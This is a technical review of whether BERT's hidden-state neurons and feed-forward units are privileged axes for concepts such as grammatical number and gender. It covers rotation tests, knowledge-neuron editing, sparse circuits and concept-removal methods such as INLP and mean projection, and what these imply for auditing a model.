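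Now train a new probe on a set S of neurons. Its best strategy is to weight each neuron i in proportion to uᵢ. Let s be the set's share of the squared weights, which is the sum of uᵢ² over the neurons in S. Measured in noise standard deviations, each average then lies 2.5√s from the midpoint between the classes, and the probe's accuracy is

Φ(2.5√s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The weights of a random direction are themselves close to normally distributed, which gives the shares in the table.

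| Neurons available to the probe | s | 2.5√s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 1 | 2.50 | 99.4% |
| The 50 with the largest weights | 0.33 | 1.44 | 92.5% |
| A random 50 | 0.065 | 0.64 | 74% |
| The 50 with the smallest weights | 0.00014 | 0.03 | 51% |

In a ranking study, a probe using 6.5% of the neurons would score within seven points of the full probe, while one using the bottom 50 would do little better than guessing.

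If the concept instead had equal weight on exactly 50 neurons and none on the others, the top 50 would reach 99.4%, a random 50 about 73% and the bottom 50 exactly 50%. Only the top set's result differs much between the two cases, and a researcher who sees 92.5% cannot know what an unaligned concept would have scored.

Rotating the hidden states at random and ranking the new axes gives that baseline. The concept stored along a random direction would still give about 92.5% with its best 50 axes. The concept stored on 50 neurons would fall from 99.4% to 92.5%, because the rotation makes its direction random too. For BERT, the baseline has to come from rotating real hidden states, because their noise is neither equal nor independent across neurons.

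### Matching axes between language models

De Varda and colleagues made this comparison on 12 language models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. BERT was not among them. All 12 models predict text from left to right, and all but the Mamba models are Transformers.

An axis can be privileged because it recurs in another system or because it matches a human concept. The researchers tested both senses with the same procedure. A neuron's response profile is its list of values over a set of sentences. For every unit in a target system, the researchers found the neuron whose profile correlated most strongly with that unit, positively or negatively. They chose the match on one part of the data and measured its correlation on another. The alignment score is the average of these measured correlations over all the target units.

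They then applied a fraction α of a random rotation to the model's hidden states and repeated the matching. Increasing α moved the axes gradually from the original ones (α = 0) to fully random ones (α = 1). They averaged over ten rotations. If the original axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same as α increased.

The first test compared Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, with each of the other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different random start. All the models read the same 627 sentences. The average alignment was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 on random ones, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Alignment was higher on the original axes in all 12 comparisons.

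The rotated score is surprisingly high. If two models' hidden states were random rotations of each other and varied equally in every direction, the best of 768 neurons would correlate with a target neuron at only about 0.12. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so many neurons probably follow the same few dominant directions. Only about 8% of the unrotated score of 0.27 depends on the choice of axes, so that score alone is not good evidence that individual neurons recur.

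The result is consistent, but the 12 comparisons are not independent. Pythia-160M is in all of them, the GPT-2 models come from one family, and the Mamba models come from another. The significance tests, however, treat the models as independent.

### Agreement between training runs

The copy of Pythia-160M trained from a different random start matched the original better than any other model did, with an alignment of 0.30. But a random rotation lowered this score by about as much as it lowered the other models' scores. Sharing an architecture and size made the hidden states more similar but did not increase the advantage of the neuron axes.

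De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of retrained Pythia models through training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero, so the architecture alone contributed little to it. By the end of training, the gap had grown to between 0.009 and 0.017 across the five sizes, with most of the increase coming after about 60 billion tokens.

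In the four larger model sizes, alignment on both the original and rotated axes rose early, fell and then partly recovered, while the small gap between the two grew slowly. Researchers who tracked only how well neurons match across runs could therefore mistake a change in the overall geometry for a change in the axes.

Brown and colleagues found that agreement between separately trained vision networks rose significantly when they froze the same few early layers in both. Sharing early layers thus gives later layers more similar axes. A language model retrained from a new random start shares no layers with the original, so it lacks this source of similarity.

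BERT's outliers recur across training runs at different indices, but this doesn't show that its other neurons do too. The agreement that Jalouzot and colleagues found between 25 retrained BERT models concerns whole layers, not single neurons, so these models would be well suited to a test that matches neurons across runs.

### Brain responses to sentences

De Varda and colleagues next matched neurons to the activity of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, in people who had read the same sentences in a scanner. Within areas that respond to language, they selected the 10% of voxels in each person that responded most selectively to language, then kept the 20% of those with the most repeatable responses between sessions. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both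 experiments.

These correlations are small partly because the data are noisy. Even the selected voxels' responses correlated between sessions at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average.

The second result also depends on whether negative correlations count as matches. When the researchers required positive correlations, as earlier work had done, the advantage of the original axes became marginal in the second experiment. They traced this to the largest GPT-2, whose neurons in late layers all vary together with the same sign. A random rotation mixes the signs, so more of its axes can match a voxel that responds in the opposite direction. Allowing negative matches removed the rotated axes' unfair advantage.

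### Linguistic features

The third test is closest to the question about BERT because its targets are linguistic features. The table gives the average advantage of the original axes, the number of models in which they had an advantage, and the score of the best rotation found for all the features together.

| Target | What an axis has to predict | Original minus random axes | Models with an advantage | Score after best shared rotation |
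|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | Whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Syntax | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Categories | Whether a thing is in the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" or "gems") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Perception | How strongly people associate a word with each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
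| Emotion | How pleasant, exciting and controllable people find what a word refers to | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

The syntax row averages 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The advantage ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 across the 12 kinds and was significant for eight. It seemed larger for agreement and irregular word forms than for contrasts that depend only on sentence structure.

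None of these targets is quite the kind of concept that ranking studies look for in BERT. The subject-verb agreement test labels whether a sentence is correct, not whether its subject is plural. A neuron that perfectly distinguished singular from plural could be useless here, because both correct and incorrect sentences can have singular or plural subjects. The researchers also averaged the hidden states of all the words in a sentence, whereas part-of-speech probes examine each word separately. The test shows that some linguistic information aligns slightly better with the original axes than with rotated ones, but not whether BERT has neurons for nouns, tense or number.

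### The best rotation

A comparison with random axes shows whether neurons are better than arbitrary directions, but not how close they come to the best ones. De Varda and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation that gave the highest alignment with each target. They wrote the rotation as Q = exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a rotation, so they could adjust its entries by gradient descent without distorting distances. They selected the best rotation on one part of the data and tested it on another.

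The best rotation beat the original axes on every target in all 12 models. The researchers describe the axes as "partially canonical", meaning better than random but much worse than the best rotation.

For a single label, searching for the best rotation amounts to searching for one good direction, much as a linear probe does. The best rotation's high score confirms that a feature can be read far better from a direction than from the best neuron. A single rotation for all the features scored about as well as a separate rotation for each, with no difference larger than 0.015. Even the smallest models have 768 axes, so one rotation can fit all 23 targets, counting each rating separately, if their best directions are roughly perpendicular.

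For brain responses, the original axes came closer to the best ones. Across all language voxels in the first experiment, the scores were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the original axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The neurons therefore scored about a third of the way from random to best, as they did in the second experiment.

### How an outlier can imitate alignment

Results can differ between the original and random axes even when a concept isn't aligned more closely with individual neurons. Suppose 767 neurons have a standard deviation of 1, and the last has one of 20 but contains nothing about the concept. On the original axes, this outlier doesn't affect the other neurons. A random rotation spreads it over every axis and raises the average variance from 1 to about 1.52. Each axis then has a standard deviation of about 1.23, so its correlation with the concept is almost a fifth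 lower than if the last neuron also had a standard deviation of 1.

This drop would appear even for a concept along a random direction, and it is larger than the 8% drop in alignment between language models. Rescaling each neuron to the same standard deviation before rotating prevents this larger drop. De Varda and colleagues standardised the coordinates, but they don't make clear whether they did so before or after the rotation. They also left out the first token and some final tokens, because their hidden states were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results. Both precautions matter for BERT because it has outlier neurons and its inputs start and end with special tokens.

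### Readouts that favour a few neurons

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear probes, with a penalty on squared weights, to predict the linguistic features. They used kurtosis to measure how unevenly the weights were spread over the neurons. In every model, the kurtosis was higher on the original axes than on random ones. This isn't an artifact of the penalty, because a penalty on squared weights, unlike the penalty on absolute weights used in many ranking studies, doesn't push the weights onto a few neurons.

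The measurement supports a weaker claim than the researchers' interpretation, which is that a model reads each feature from a small subset of neurons. A probe's weights can have high kurtosis even when the concept is mostly spread across neurons. For example, suppose a probe has 763 weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and five weights of size 5. The five large weights raise the kurtosis from 3 to about 5.3, but they make up only 14% of the sum of the squared weights. The weights also belong to the probe, not to the model, so they don't show which neurons the model itself uses.

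### Stronger alignment in vision and hearing

De Varda and colleagues took their matching method from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to brains and to networks trained on images and sounds. Khosla and colleagues found axes that recurred across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They report that these axes allow a system to use fewer active neurons and shorter wiring, and to generalise better under biologically realistic limits.

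In vision networks and sensory areas of the brain, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same hidden state to represent grammar, word meaning and reasoning together, which would favour mixing them. Architecture could also explain part of the difference, because vision networks usually apply an activation function to each unit, while language models apply none to their hidden-state coordinates. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) attribute recurring axes to the demands of a shared task, but de Varda and colleagues say this account doesn't predict special axes in the hidden-state coordinates of language models.

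### Interchangeable frames for concepts

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models of the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. He found that two models trained from different random starts represented concepts along unrelated directions, which at first sight is evidence against special axes.

The "axis" in his title is the direction the model uses to score a possible next word, not a neuron. To compare the two models, Oskin lined up these output directions, then measured the angle between the two models' directions for each concept. The angle averaged 89.7°, about the same as the 91.4° for random orientations. Repeated measurements within one model differed by only about 20°, so noise can't explain the result.

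This is compatible with what de Varda and colleagues found, because the two comparisons align the models differently. Suppose each model stored every concept on its own neuron, but wrote its output words along directions spread over all the neurons. Aligning the output directions could then rotate one model's neurons into dense mixtures of the other's, making the concepts look unrelated. Matching neurons by their responses would still find the corresponding concepts. Oskin's angles measure where concepts lie relative to the output words, so they don't show how concepts lie relative to the neurons.

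His second experiment bears more directly on whether a model needs particular axes. He drew a random set of perpendicular axes before training and added a penalty that encouraged the first half of the network to make its hidden states uncorrelated along them. Seven of eight training runs succeeded. The sum of the squared correlations between coordinates was 3 to 28 times lower on the chosen axes than on the comparison axes. Accuracy on two language tests stayed within the range of ordinary models, but perplexity rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5.

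So a model can adopt axes chosen at random with little loss. But uncorrelated coordinates don't have to represent concepts. Principal components, for example, are uncorrelated, yet one component may mix tense, topic and word frequency. The experiment also trained the model with a special penalty, so it doesn't show which axes ordinary training favours.

Oskin also inserted fixed rotations halfway through the network. One kind only reordered neurons and flipped their signs, and the other mixed all 768 neurons. A separate scale and shift for each neuron could undo nearly all of the first kind (a relative error of 0.05) but much less of the second (0.34). The normalisation step therefore makes the neuron axes special. Models trained with either kind of rotation still performed about as well as ordinary ones, so the network can learn to compensate.

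### Reading categories from signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that the original axes are already good enough for reading concepts and that a learned rotation adds almost nothing. The method uses only the sign of each coordinate.

One researcher ran every word or word piece in the vocabulary through a model on its own and recorded whether each neuron's value was positive or negative. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or countries, he picked 50 examples and kept the neurons whose sign best separated those examples from the rest of the vocabulary. A new word's score is the share of these neurons that have the expected sign. He measured success by AUC, the probability that a word in the category scores higher than a word outside it. Across four language models, the average AUC was between 0.975 and 0.993.

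The controls included untrained models, random sets of example words and random weights. They show that the patterns come from training and reflect real categories. But Nalagatla never rotated the hidden states, so he didn't test whether the original axes are better than others.

His main evidence for alignment comes from a trained linear probe, which raised the average AUC only from 0.981 to 0.9997. For 99.9% of the informative neurons he checked, the probe's weight had the same sign as the neuron's link to the category. He takes this to mean that the probe learned to use the axes separately instead of a rotated direction.

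The random direction in the opening illustration would produce the same agreement, although it has no relation to the axes. For that direction, neuron i's best weight and the gap between its two class averages are both proportional to uᵢ, so their signs agree for every neuron. Counting the signs of all 768 neurons would give an accuracy of 94% and an AUC of 0.988, compared with an AUC of 0.9998 for the best weighted sum. Nalagatla's models and categories are different, but these figures show that reading signs can work without special neurons.

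Other results in his paper point to a distributed encoding. In one model with 2,560 coordinates, each feature he found without labels used about 897 coordinates. When he flipped the signs of a category's neurons while the model ran, the model gave much lower scores to words in that category, while flipping random neurons had far less effect. But the effect appeared only when he flipped more than about 200 to 500 coordinates. By the definitions used here for BERT, a concept that depends on hundreds of neurons is distributed, even if each neuron's sign carries some information about it.

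### Axes learned from the hidden states

Researchers can also compare the neurons with learned axes instead of random ones, to see how closely the two sets align. One way to learn the axes is independent component analysis (ICA). It first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. In practice, this often means looking for coordinates whose values are far from normally distributed.

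For example, suppose two independent features each take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, so each has a kurtosis of 1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate is 0 half the time and 1.4 or −1.4 a quarter of the time each. Its kurtosis is 2, closer to the 3 of a normal distribution. ICA would undo the rotation, because mixing independent features makes them look more normal. If both features were normally distributed, every rotation would look the same and ICA could not identify the original axes.

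If each of BERT's neurons carried an independent concept with a clearly non-normal distribution, ICA would return roughly the neurons themselves. Wang and colleagues found that most of BERT's neurons have nearly normally distributed values, which suggests that ICA would not return the neurons, although an independent component could also be close to normal.

Dictionary learning drops the requirement that there be only 768 axes. It learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. For each hidden state h, it keeps the following quantity small:

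‖h − Σₖ aₖdₖ‖² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|.

The first term measures the error, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty applies to the amounts aₖ, not to the number of neurons each direction involves. If we rotate the hidden states and the directions together, neither term changes.

Neither method therefore tests for special neurons by itself. ICA also finds the same components whether it starts from the neurons or from a random rotation of them. Matching components from two training runs of BERT would show that the runs share meaningful directions, but each direction could still have weight on hundreds of neurons. Interpretable components would support the view that BERT stores concepts along directions, but they would not show whether those directions are single neurons.

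The weights of the learned directions are more informative. In a random direction, the largest of 768 squared weights is typically about 1.4% of the total, and the largest 50 make up about a third. If the top neurons had much larger shares in the directions that ICA or dictionary learning finds in BERT, that would be good evidence that the directions align with single neurons. Rescaling the hidden states can change the weights, so researchers would have to apply the same steps to the rotated axes.

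### What remains to be tested on BERT

De Varda and colleagues knew of no earlier direct test of whether a large language model's axes are arbitrary when they published their results. Their test did not include BERT, and none of the BERT ranking studies described earlier repeated its ranking on rotated axes. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared BERT's neurons with random directions, but they asked annotators to find patterns in sentences and did not measure grammatical information.

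BERT might have more privileged axes than the 12 models do, because its separate LayerNorm gains act directly on the hidden state. It might also tend to spread concepts out more, because it was trained with dropout. There is too little evidence to predict which effect is larger, so the small gaps in other models can't replace a measurement on BERT.

A test on BERT would also need to measure individual concepts, because an average gap of 0.02 could mean that every neuron is slightly better than a random axis, or that a few neurons are much better and the rest are ordinary. For part of speech, tense and number, researchers would need to report how well the best neuron and the best 50 neurons predict each label, and the same figures for the axes of many random rotations. If the best neurons beat the best axes from almost all the rotations for tense but not for part of speech, BERT's original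 axes would be special for tense but not for part of speech.

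## Feed-forward units inside BERT

Any special status that BERT's hidden-state neurons have comes from details such as LayerNorm and Adam. The 3,072 feed-forward units in each layer may be special for a simpler reason, which is that the activation function acts on each unit separately. Researchers have found a few of these units that affect how BERT completes particular facts, and two that affect whether it predicts "this" or "these". Their papers call the units "neurons", so readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about the hidden state.

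### Why GELU fixes the axes

Each unit starts as a weighted sum of the 768 hidden-state neurons, plus a constant. BERT then applies an activation function called GELU,

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal value is below x. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, while large negative ones become nearly zero.

Suppose a block has only two units, and we rotate their inputs by 45 degrees before GELU. To keep the network's behaviour the same, the matrix after GELU would have to turn the new outputs back into the old ones.

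| Original inputs | Original outputs | Rotated inputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | (1.95, −0.05) | (2.83, 0) | (2.82, 0) |
| (−2, 2) | (−0.05, 1.95) | (−2.83, 0) | (−0.01, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

No matrix can turn the new outputs back into the original ones. The new outputs all lie on one line, so a matrix that turns (2.82, 0) into (1.95, −0.05) must turn (−0.01, 0) into almost exactly (0, 0), but the original output was (−0.05, 1.95). Adding a constant doesn't help, because in the last row (0, 0) must map to (0, 0).

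Reordering the feed-forward units along with their weights leaves BERT's output unchanged, but replacing them with mixtures of one another generally changes it. The architecture therefore privileges the units' axes regardless of how the model is trained, though concepts don't have to align with those axes.

### Rotating the activation function

Bird used his small image networks to test whether an activation function really draws a network's internal vectors towards its axes. They were autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, and he trained them on handwritten digits and small photographs. For perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, their activation function is

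σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ.

To find out where the compressed vectors lay, he rotated a "spotlight" through the planes spanned by pairs of these directions. At each angle he measured the share of vectors within a set distance of the spotlight's centre, typically 26 degrees. In a network with 24 coordinates, the share was very low at all angles before training. After training it rose and fell as the spotlight turned, with peaks along the activation function's directions. When he repeated the measurement in another network, using the coordinate axes or random directions instead, he found no comparable pattern.

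Bird trained with gradient descent and momentum, without normalisation, so neither Adam nor LayerNorm can explain the result. The main network also had no activation function before the compressed layer, so the vectors clustered because of what the earlier weights had learned, not because tanh squashed them together.

However, when Bird used 25 evenly spaced directions in 24 dimensions, the vectors in the small networks clustered away from those directions. Privileged axes can therefore shape a representation even when its vectors don't cluster on them.

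The evidence on concepts is weaker. In the larger photograph network, Bird picked out an axis with negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs and horses. He interprets it as detecting the absence of sky and water. Several other axes responded similarly, but some showed no such difference. These are also tiny image networks with a tanh-like activation function, so the results support the general argument about activation functions more than any claim about BERT.

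### A few units per fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the units in BERT-base that help it recall facts. They gave the model sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and examined the feed-forward units at the position of the blank. Each of the model's 12 layers has 3,072 of these units, for a total of 36,864.

They scored each unit with integrated gradients, a method for dividing responsibility for a prediction among parts of a network. If w̄ is the unit's normal value and P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the unit has the value w, its score is

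w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα,

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the unit's value. As α rises from 0 to 1, the unit goes from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

For a single unit, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by setting that unit to zero. For example, if zeroing a unit lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.45, the unit's score is 0.15.

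A unit might score well because it responds to the wording of one sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore expressed each fact in about nine ways on average. For each wording, they kept the units that scored more than 20% of the highest score, then selected those shared by most of the wordings. They applied this method to 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as birthplace and capital city. For comparison, they repeated the selection using each unit's activation as its score.

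| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Units per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Units shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Units shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability after zeroing the units | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling the units | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The selected units clearly affect the answers and are fairly specific to a relation. But the figure of about four units per fact doesn't measure how many units contribute to a fact, because it is mostly a consequence of the settings. Dai and colleagues first required a unit to appear for 70% of the wordings, then adjusted this threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five units.

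The effect of zeroing also follows partly from how the units were selected, because the score measures what happens when a unit goes to zero. The size of the drop is more informative. With its selected units at zero, BERT kept on average about 71% of the probability it had given to the right answer, so the rest of the network still supplied most of it.

Setting a feed-forward unit to zero resembles switching it off, because GELU already outputs a value near zero when the unit's input is strongly negative. Zero is a less natural value for hidden-state neurons, whose averages can be far from zero.

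### Editing facts through the units

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts. Each unit has 768 output weights, which determine what it adds to the hidden state when active. For about four selected units, they subtracted the old answer's word embedding from these weights and added eight times the new answer's embedding.

Editing the chosen units changed BERT's answer for 48.5% of the facts and made the intended new answer its top prediction for 34.4%. Editing the same number of random units changed 4.7% of the answers and never made the intended answer the top prediction.

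This doesn't show that the old fact was stored in those units, because the edit makes each unit push the hidden state strongly towards the new word whenever it is active, whatever the unit did before. Random units are a weak control because many will be nearly inactive for the sentence, so their new output weights hardly matter. Units that are equally active but have low attribution scores would have been a better control.

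Deleting a whole relation is closer to a test of storage. Dai and colleagues chose the 20 units that appeared most often among a relation's facts and set their output weights to zero. Deleting places of birth raised perplexity by 107% for that relation and 1% for others. Deleting places of work raised it by 141% and 10%, respectively. Deleting citizenship was less effective, raising it by 37% and 4%.

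### One unit for "these" and "those"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar in the same version of BERT. Grammar gives a clearer test than facts because a plural noun rules out "this" and "that", while a wrong capital could be any city. They used 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

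Two units in the upper layers stood out. Counting from 0, unit 1094 in layer 9 met the selection criteria for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and for none paired with "this" or "that". Unit 2096 in layer 10 showed the opposite pattern less reliably, meeting the criteria for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that", although the appendix gives these figures as 88% and 81%.

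Zeroing the plural unit made BERT less likely to predict plural words and more likely to predict most singular ones. The effect extended to words that were not used to find the unit, such as "several", "both" and "every". This seems to be strong evidence that the unit encodes grammatical number.

However, zeroing the unit also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the unit reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. They say such units store "token expression patterns", which they argue don't amount to knowledge of grammar or of facts.

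They also object that zeroing the units rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. The table gives the share of sentence pairs in which BERT preferred the grammatical determiner.

| Type of sentence | Before zeroing | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner followed by a noun | 100% | 94.8% |
| With an irregular plural, such as "oases" | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| With an adjective in between | 97.1% | 94.4% |
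| With an adjective and an irregular plural | 97.4% | 95.4% |

These small changes are compatible with the 29% average drop that Dai and colleagues measured for facts. If BERT gives "those" a probability of 60% and "that" 2%, a 29% drop still leaves "those" at about 43%, so a unit can contribute noticeably to a prediction without deciding it. The results rule out the stronger claim that BERT's choice of determiner depends on one or two units.

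The number of units also depends on which word BERT has to predict. When Niu and colleagues tested the noun instead of the determiner ("that store" against "that stores"), they listed around 30 units each for singular and plural. A single unit can favour a handful of determiners, but nouns are far more varied. If one unit stood for "plural" in general, it should have been enough for both tests.

Some units also appear on more than one list. For reflexive pronouns, the masculine list has three units and the feminine list has two, with one unit on both. The other feminine unit is also the only one listed for singular reflexives. It may just favour the word "herself", which would fit an explanation based on particular words better than one based on grammatical categories.

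### Sparse circuits in Llama

Two units are too few to control agreement in BERT, but a few hundred can be enough in a newer model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can reproduce the model's behaviour when all other components are held at their average values.

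Researchers have compared feed-forward units with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each internal vector from a few learned directions, which is a kind of dictionary learning. Researchers often prefer these features to individual units because they expect concepts to be spread across units.

The test sentences came in four patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have" or "has". For each pattern, Arora and colleagues ranked the components on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. If m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, their main measure was

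faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty),

where m_empty is the preference with every component in the comparison at its average. A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's full preference. They also did the reverse, averaging only the circuit, to check that little of the preference survived without it.

About 200 feed-forward units gave nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly matching the sparse-autoencoder features, but this depended on how the researchers chose the units. When they used integrated gradients, circuits of units still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of features. The gap closed when they used RelP, which calculates each unit's contribution by treating the model's non-linear steps as linear.

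Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the coordinates of each feed-forward block's output. With integrated gradients, these circuits had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of feed-forward units. They suggest this is because the activation function is applied to each unit separately but not to the output coordinates. The output uses the same axes as the hidden state, so this is some evidence that small circuits are hard to find among hidden-state neurons.

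In a separate test on a chat version of the model, Arora and colleagues used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By changing the value of one unit, they switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. A single unit can therefore have a much larger effect in some cases than the determiner units had in BERT.

Even so, a small circuit doesn't require each unit to represent one concept. Two hundred units that each respond to a mixture of number, position and particular nouns could together produce the right verb. Arora and colleagues say their circuits still contain too many units for a person to interpret easily.

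Llama's feed-forward blocks also differ from BERT's because they are gated. Each unit's value is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through an activation function. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may help a model represent more features while keeping its units sparse. Without gates, BERT might need larger circuits of units for the same task.

### From units back to hidden-state neurons

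None of these results shows whether BERT's hidden-state neurons are special. A feed-forward unit computes GELU(a·h + c), where h is the hidden state, a is the vector of the unit's 768 input weights and c is a constant. Ignoring LayerNorm's gains, the earlier symmetry argument also applies to these units, so a network with rotated hidden states could have the same plural unit with the same effect on "these" and "those".

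If a feed-forward unit responded only to plural nouns, it would be evidence for a plural direction in the hidden state, given by the unit's input weights. That direction could coincide with a single neuron of the hidden state or have weight on all 768.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared these input directions with single neurons in GPT-2 Medium. He labelled 10,000 tokens for each of several features, including plural nouns and past-tense verbs. From each set of directions, he chose the direction that best predicted the label on half the tokens and tested it on the other half. The input directions predicted the labels better than single neurons did for most features.

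The gap was largest for whether a token has already occurred in the text, which isn't a grammatical feature. After the attention step in the second layer, the best input direction identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best neuron. GPT-2 has four times as many units as neurons in each layer, so a search for the best direction favors the units. That could explain a gap of a few points, but probably not one of 33 points.

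Kearney also tried the singular vectors of the hidden states, which are similar to principal components. In the same layer, the best of these scored 62% on repeated tokens, about the same as the best neuron. So for this feature in this model, the neuron axes had no advantage over another set of perpendicular axes, although the input directions of some feed-forward units were far better than either.

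## What this means for auditing BERT by its neurons

An auditor might examine a language model to find out whether a system that sorts job applications relies on the applicant's gender. Each layer of BERT-base has only 768 hidden-state neurons, so inspecting them one at a time looks practical. An auditor who does this might claim that a particular neuron detects gender, that removing certain neurons removes gender information, or that BERT doesn't represent gender because no neuron responds to it. All three claims depend on how BERT's representation of gender lines up with the neuron axes.

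### "This neuron detects gender"

This claim holds only if the neuron's value separates text about women from text about men, whatever else the text is about. Testing the neuron on a single corpus can't establish that. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had looked only at questions from Quora, neuron 221 would have seemed to detect song titles.

The neuron also has to predict the concept better than the best of the layer's 768 neurons would if the concept lay along a random direction. In the earlier model of such a concept, with class averages 5 noise standard deviations apart, the best neuron has about 1.4% of the direction's squared weight, so on its own it predicts the concept with an accuracy of Φ(2.5√0.014), or 62%. An auditor who searches a whole layer and finds a neuron with 62% accuracy may therefore have found only the neuron with the largest weight in a random direction.

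A neuron that separates texts with a concept from texts without it can still be a poor detector if the concept is rare. Suppose 1% of texts mention a medical condition, and a neuron correctly classifies 95% of the texts that mention one and 95% of those that don't. Only about 16% of the texts it flags would mention one.

De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis can be privileged without responding to only one thing. They conclude from rotation tests on 12 other language models that examining neurons can reveal something that rotation-insensitive methods miss, but that most of the relevant structure doesn't line up with neurons. On their account, inspecting neurons is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about a model, but those hypotheses need to be confirmed by other methods.

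### "Removing these neurons removes gender"

Deleting neurons removes BERT's information about gender only if those neurons contain all of it and no other neuron duplicates it. If gender lies along a direction with weight on every neuron, deleting the most important ones removes little of that information.

In the random-direction model, the 50 neurons with the largest weights have a third of the squared weight, which leaves two thirds for the other 718. A new probe's accuracy on those is

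Φ(2.5 × √0.667) = Φ(2.04) = 97.9%,

compared with 99.4% before the removal. Because of the square root, losing a third of the squared weight only reduces the distance between the class averages from 5 to about 4.1.

Removing the direction itself replaces h with h − u(u·h). This moves both averages, 2.5u and −2.5u, to zero, so a linear probe does no better than chance.

| Removed | Share of squared weight left | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
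|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 99.4% |
| Top 50 neurons | 0.67 | 97.9% |
| Top 200 neurons | 0.26 | 90% |
| Top 400 neurons | 0.06 | 73% |
| Top 600 neurons | 0.006 | 57% |
| The one direction | 0 | 50% |

An auditor would have to remove about 640 of the 768 neurons to bring the accuracy down to 55%, and this would also remove most of the other information BERT represents.

If the concept had weight only on the 50 removed neurons, accuracy would fall to 50%. But even a concept aligned with single neurons can survive their removal if other neurons also encode it. In Matton and de Oliveira's fine-tuned sentiment model, for example, removing the best few neurons would have left dozens of good substitutes.

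### Removing gender directions from BERT

Real hidden states are more complicated than this model because their noise is correlated across neurons. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removes many directions in turn using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Hernandez and Andreas also tried. Each round trains a new linear classifier to predict gender, scales its weights w to length 1, and replaces every hidden state h with h − w(w·h).

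INLP needs many steps because the most predictive direction usually differs from the direction between the class averages. If δ is the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the best linear classifier for normally distributed classes has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Removing that direction leaves part of δ behind, unless the noise is equal in every direction.

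Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, remove δ instead, a method called mean projection. For a concept with two values,

h′ = h − δ (δ·h) / (δ·δ).

A single projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

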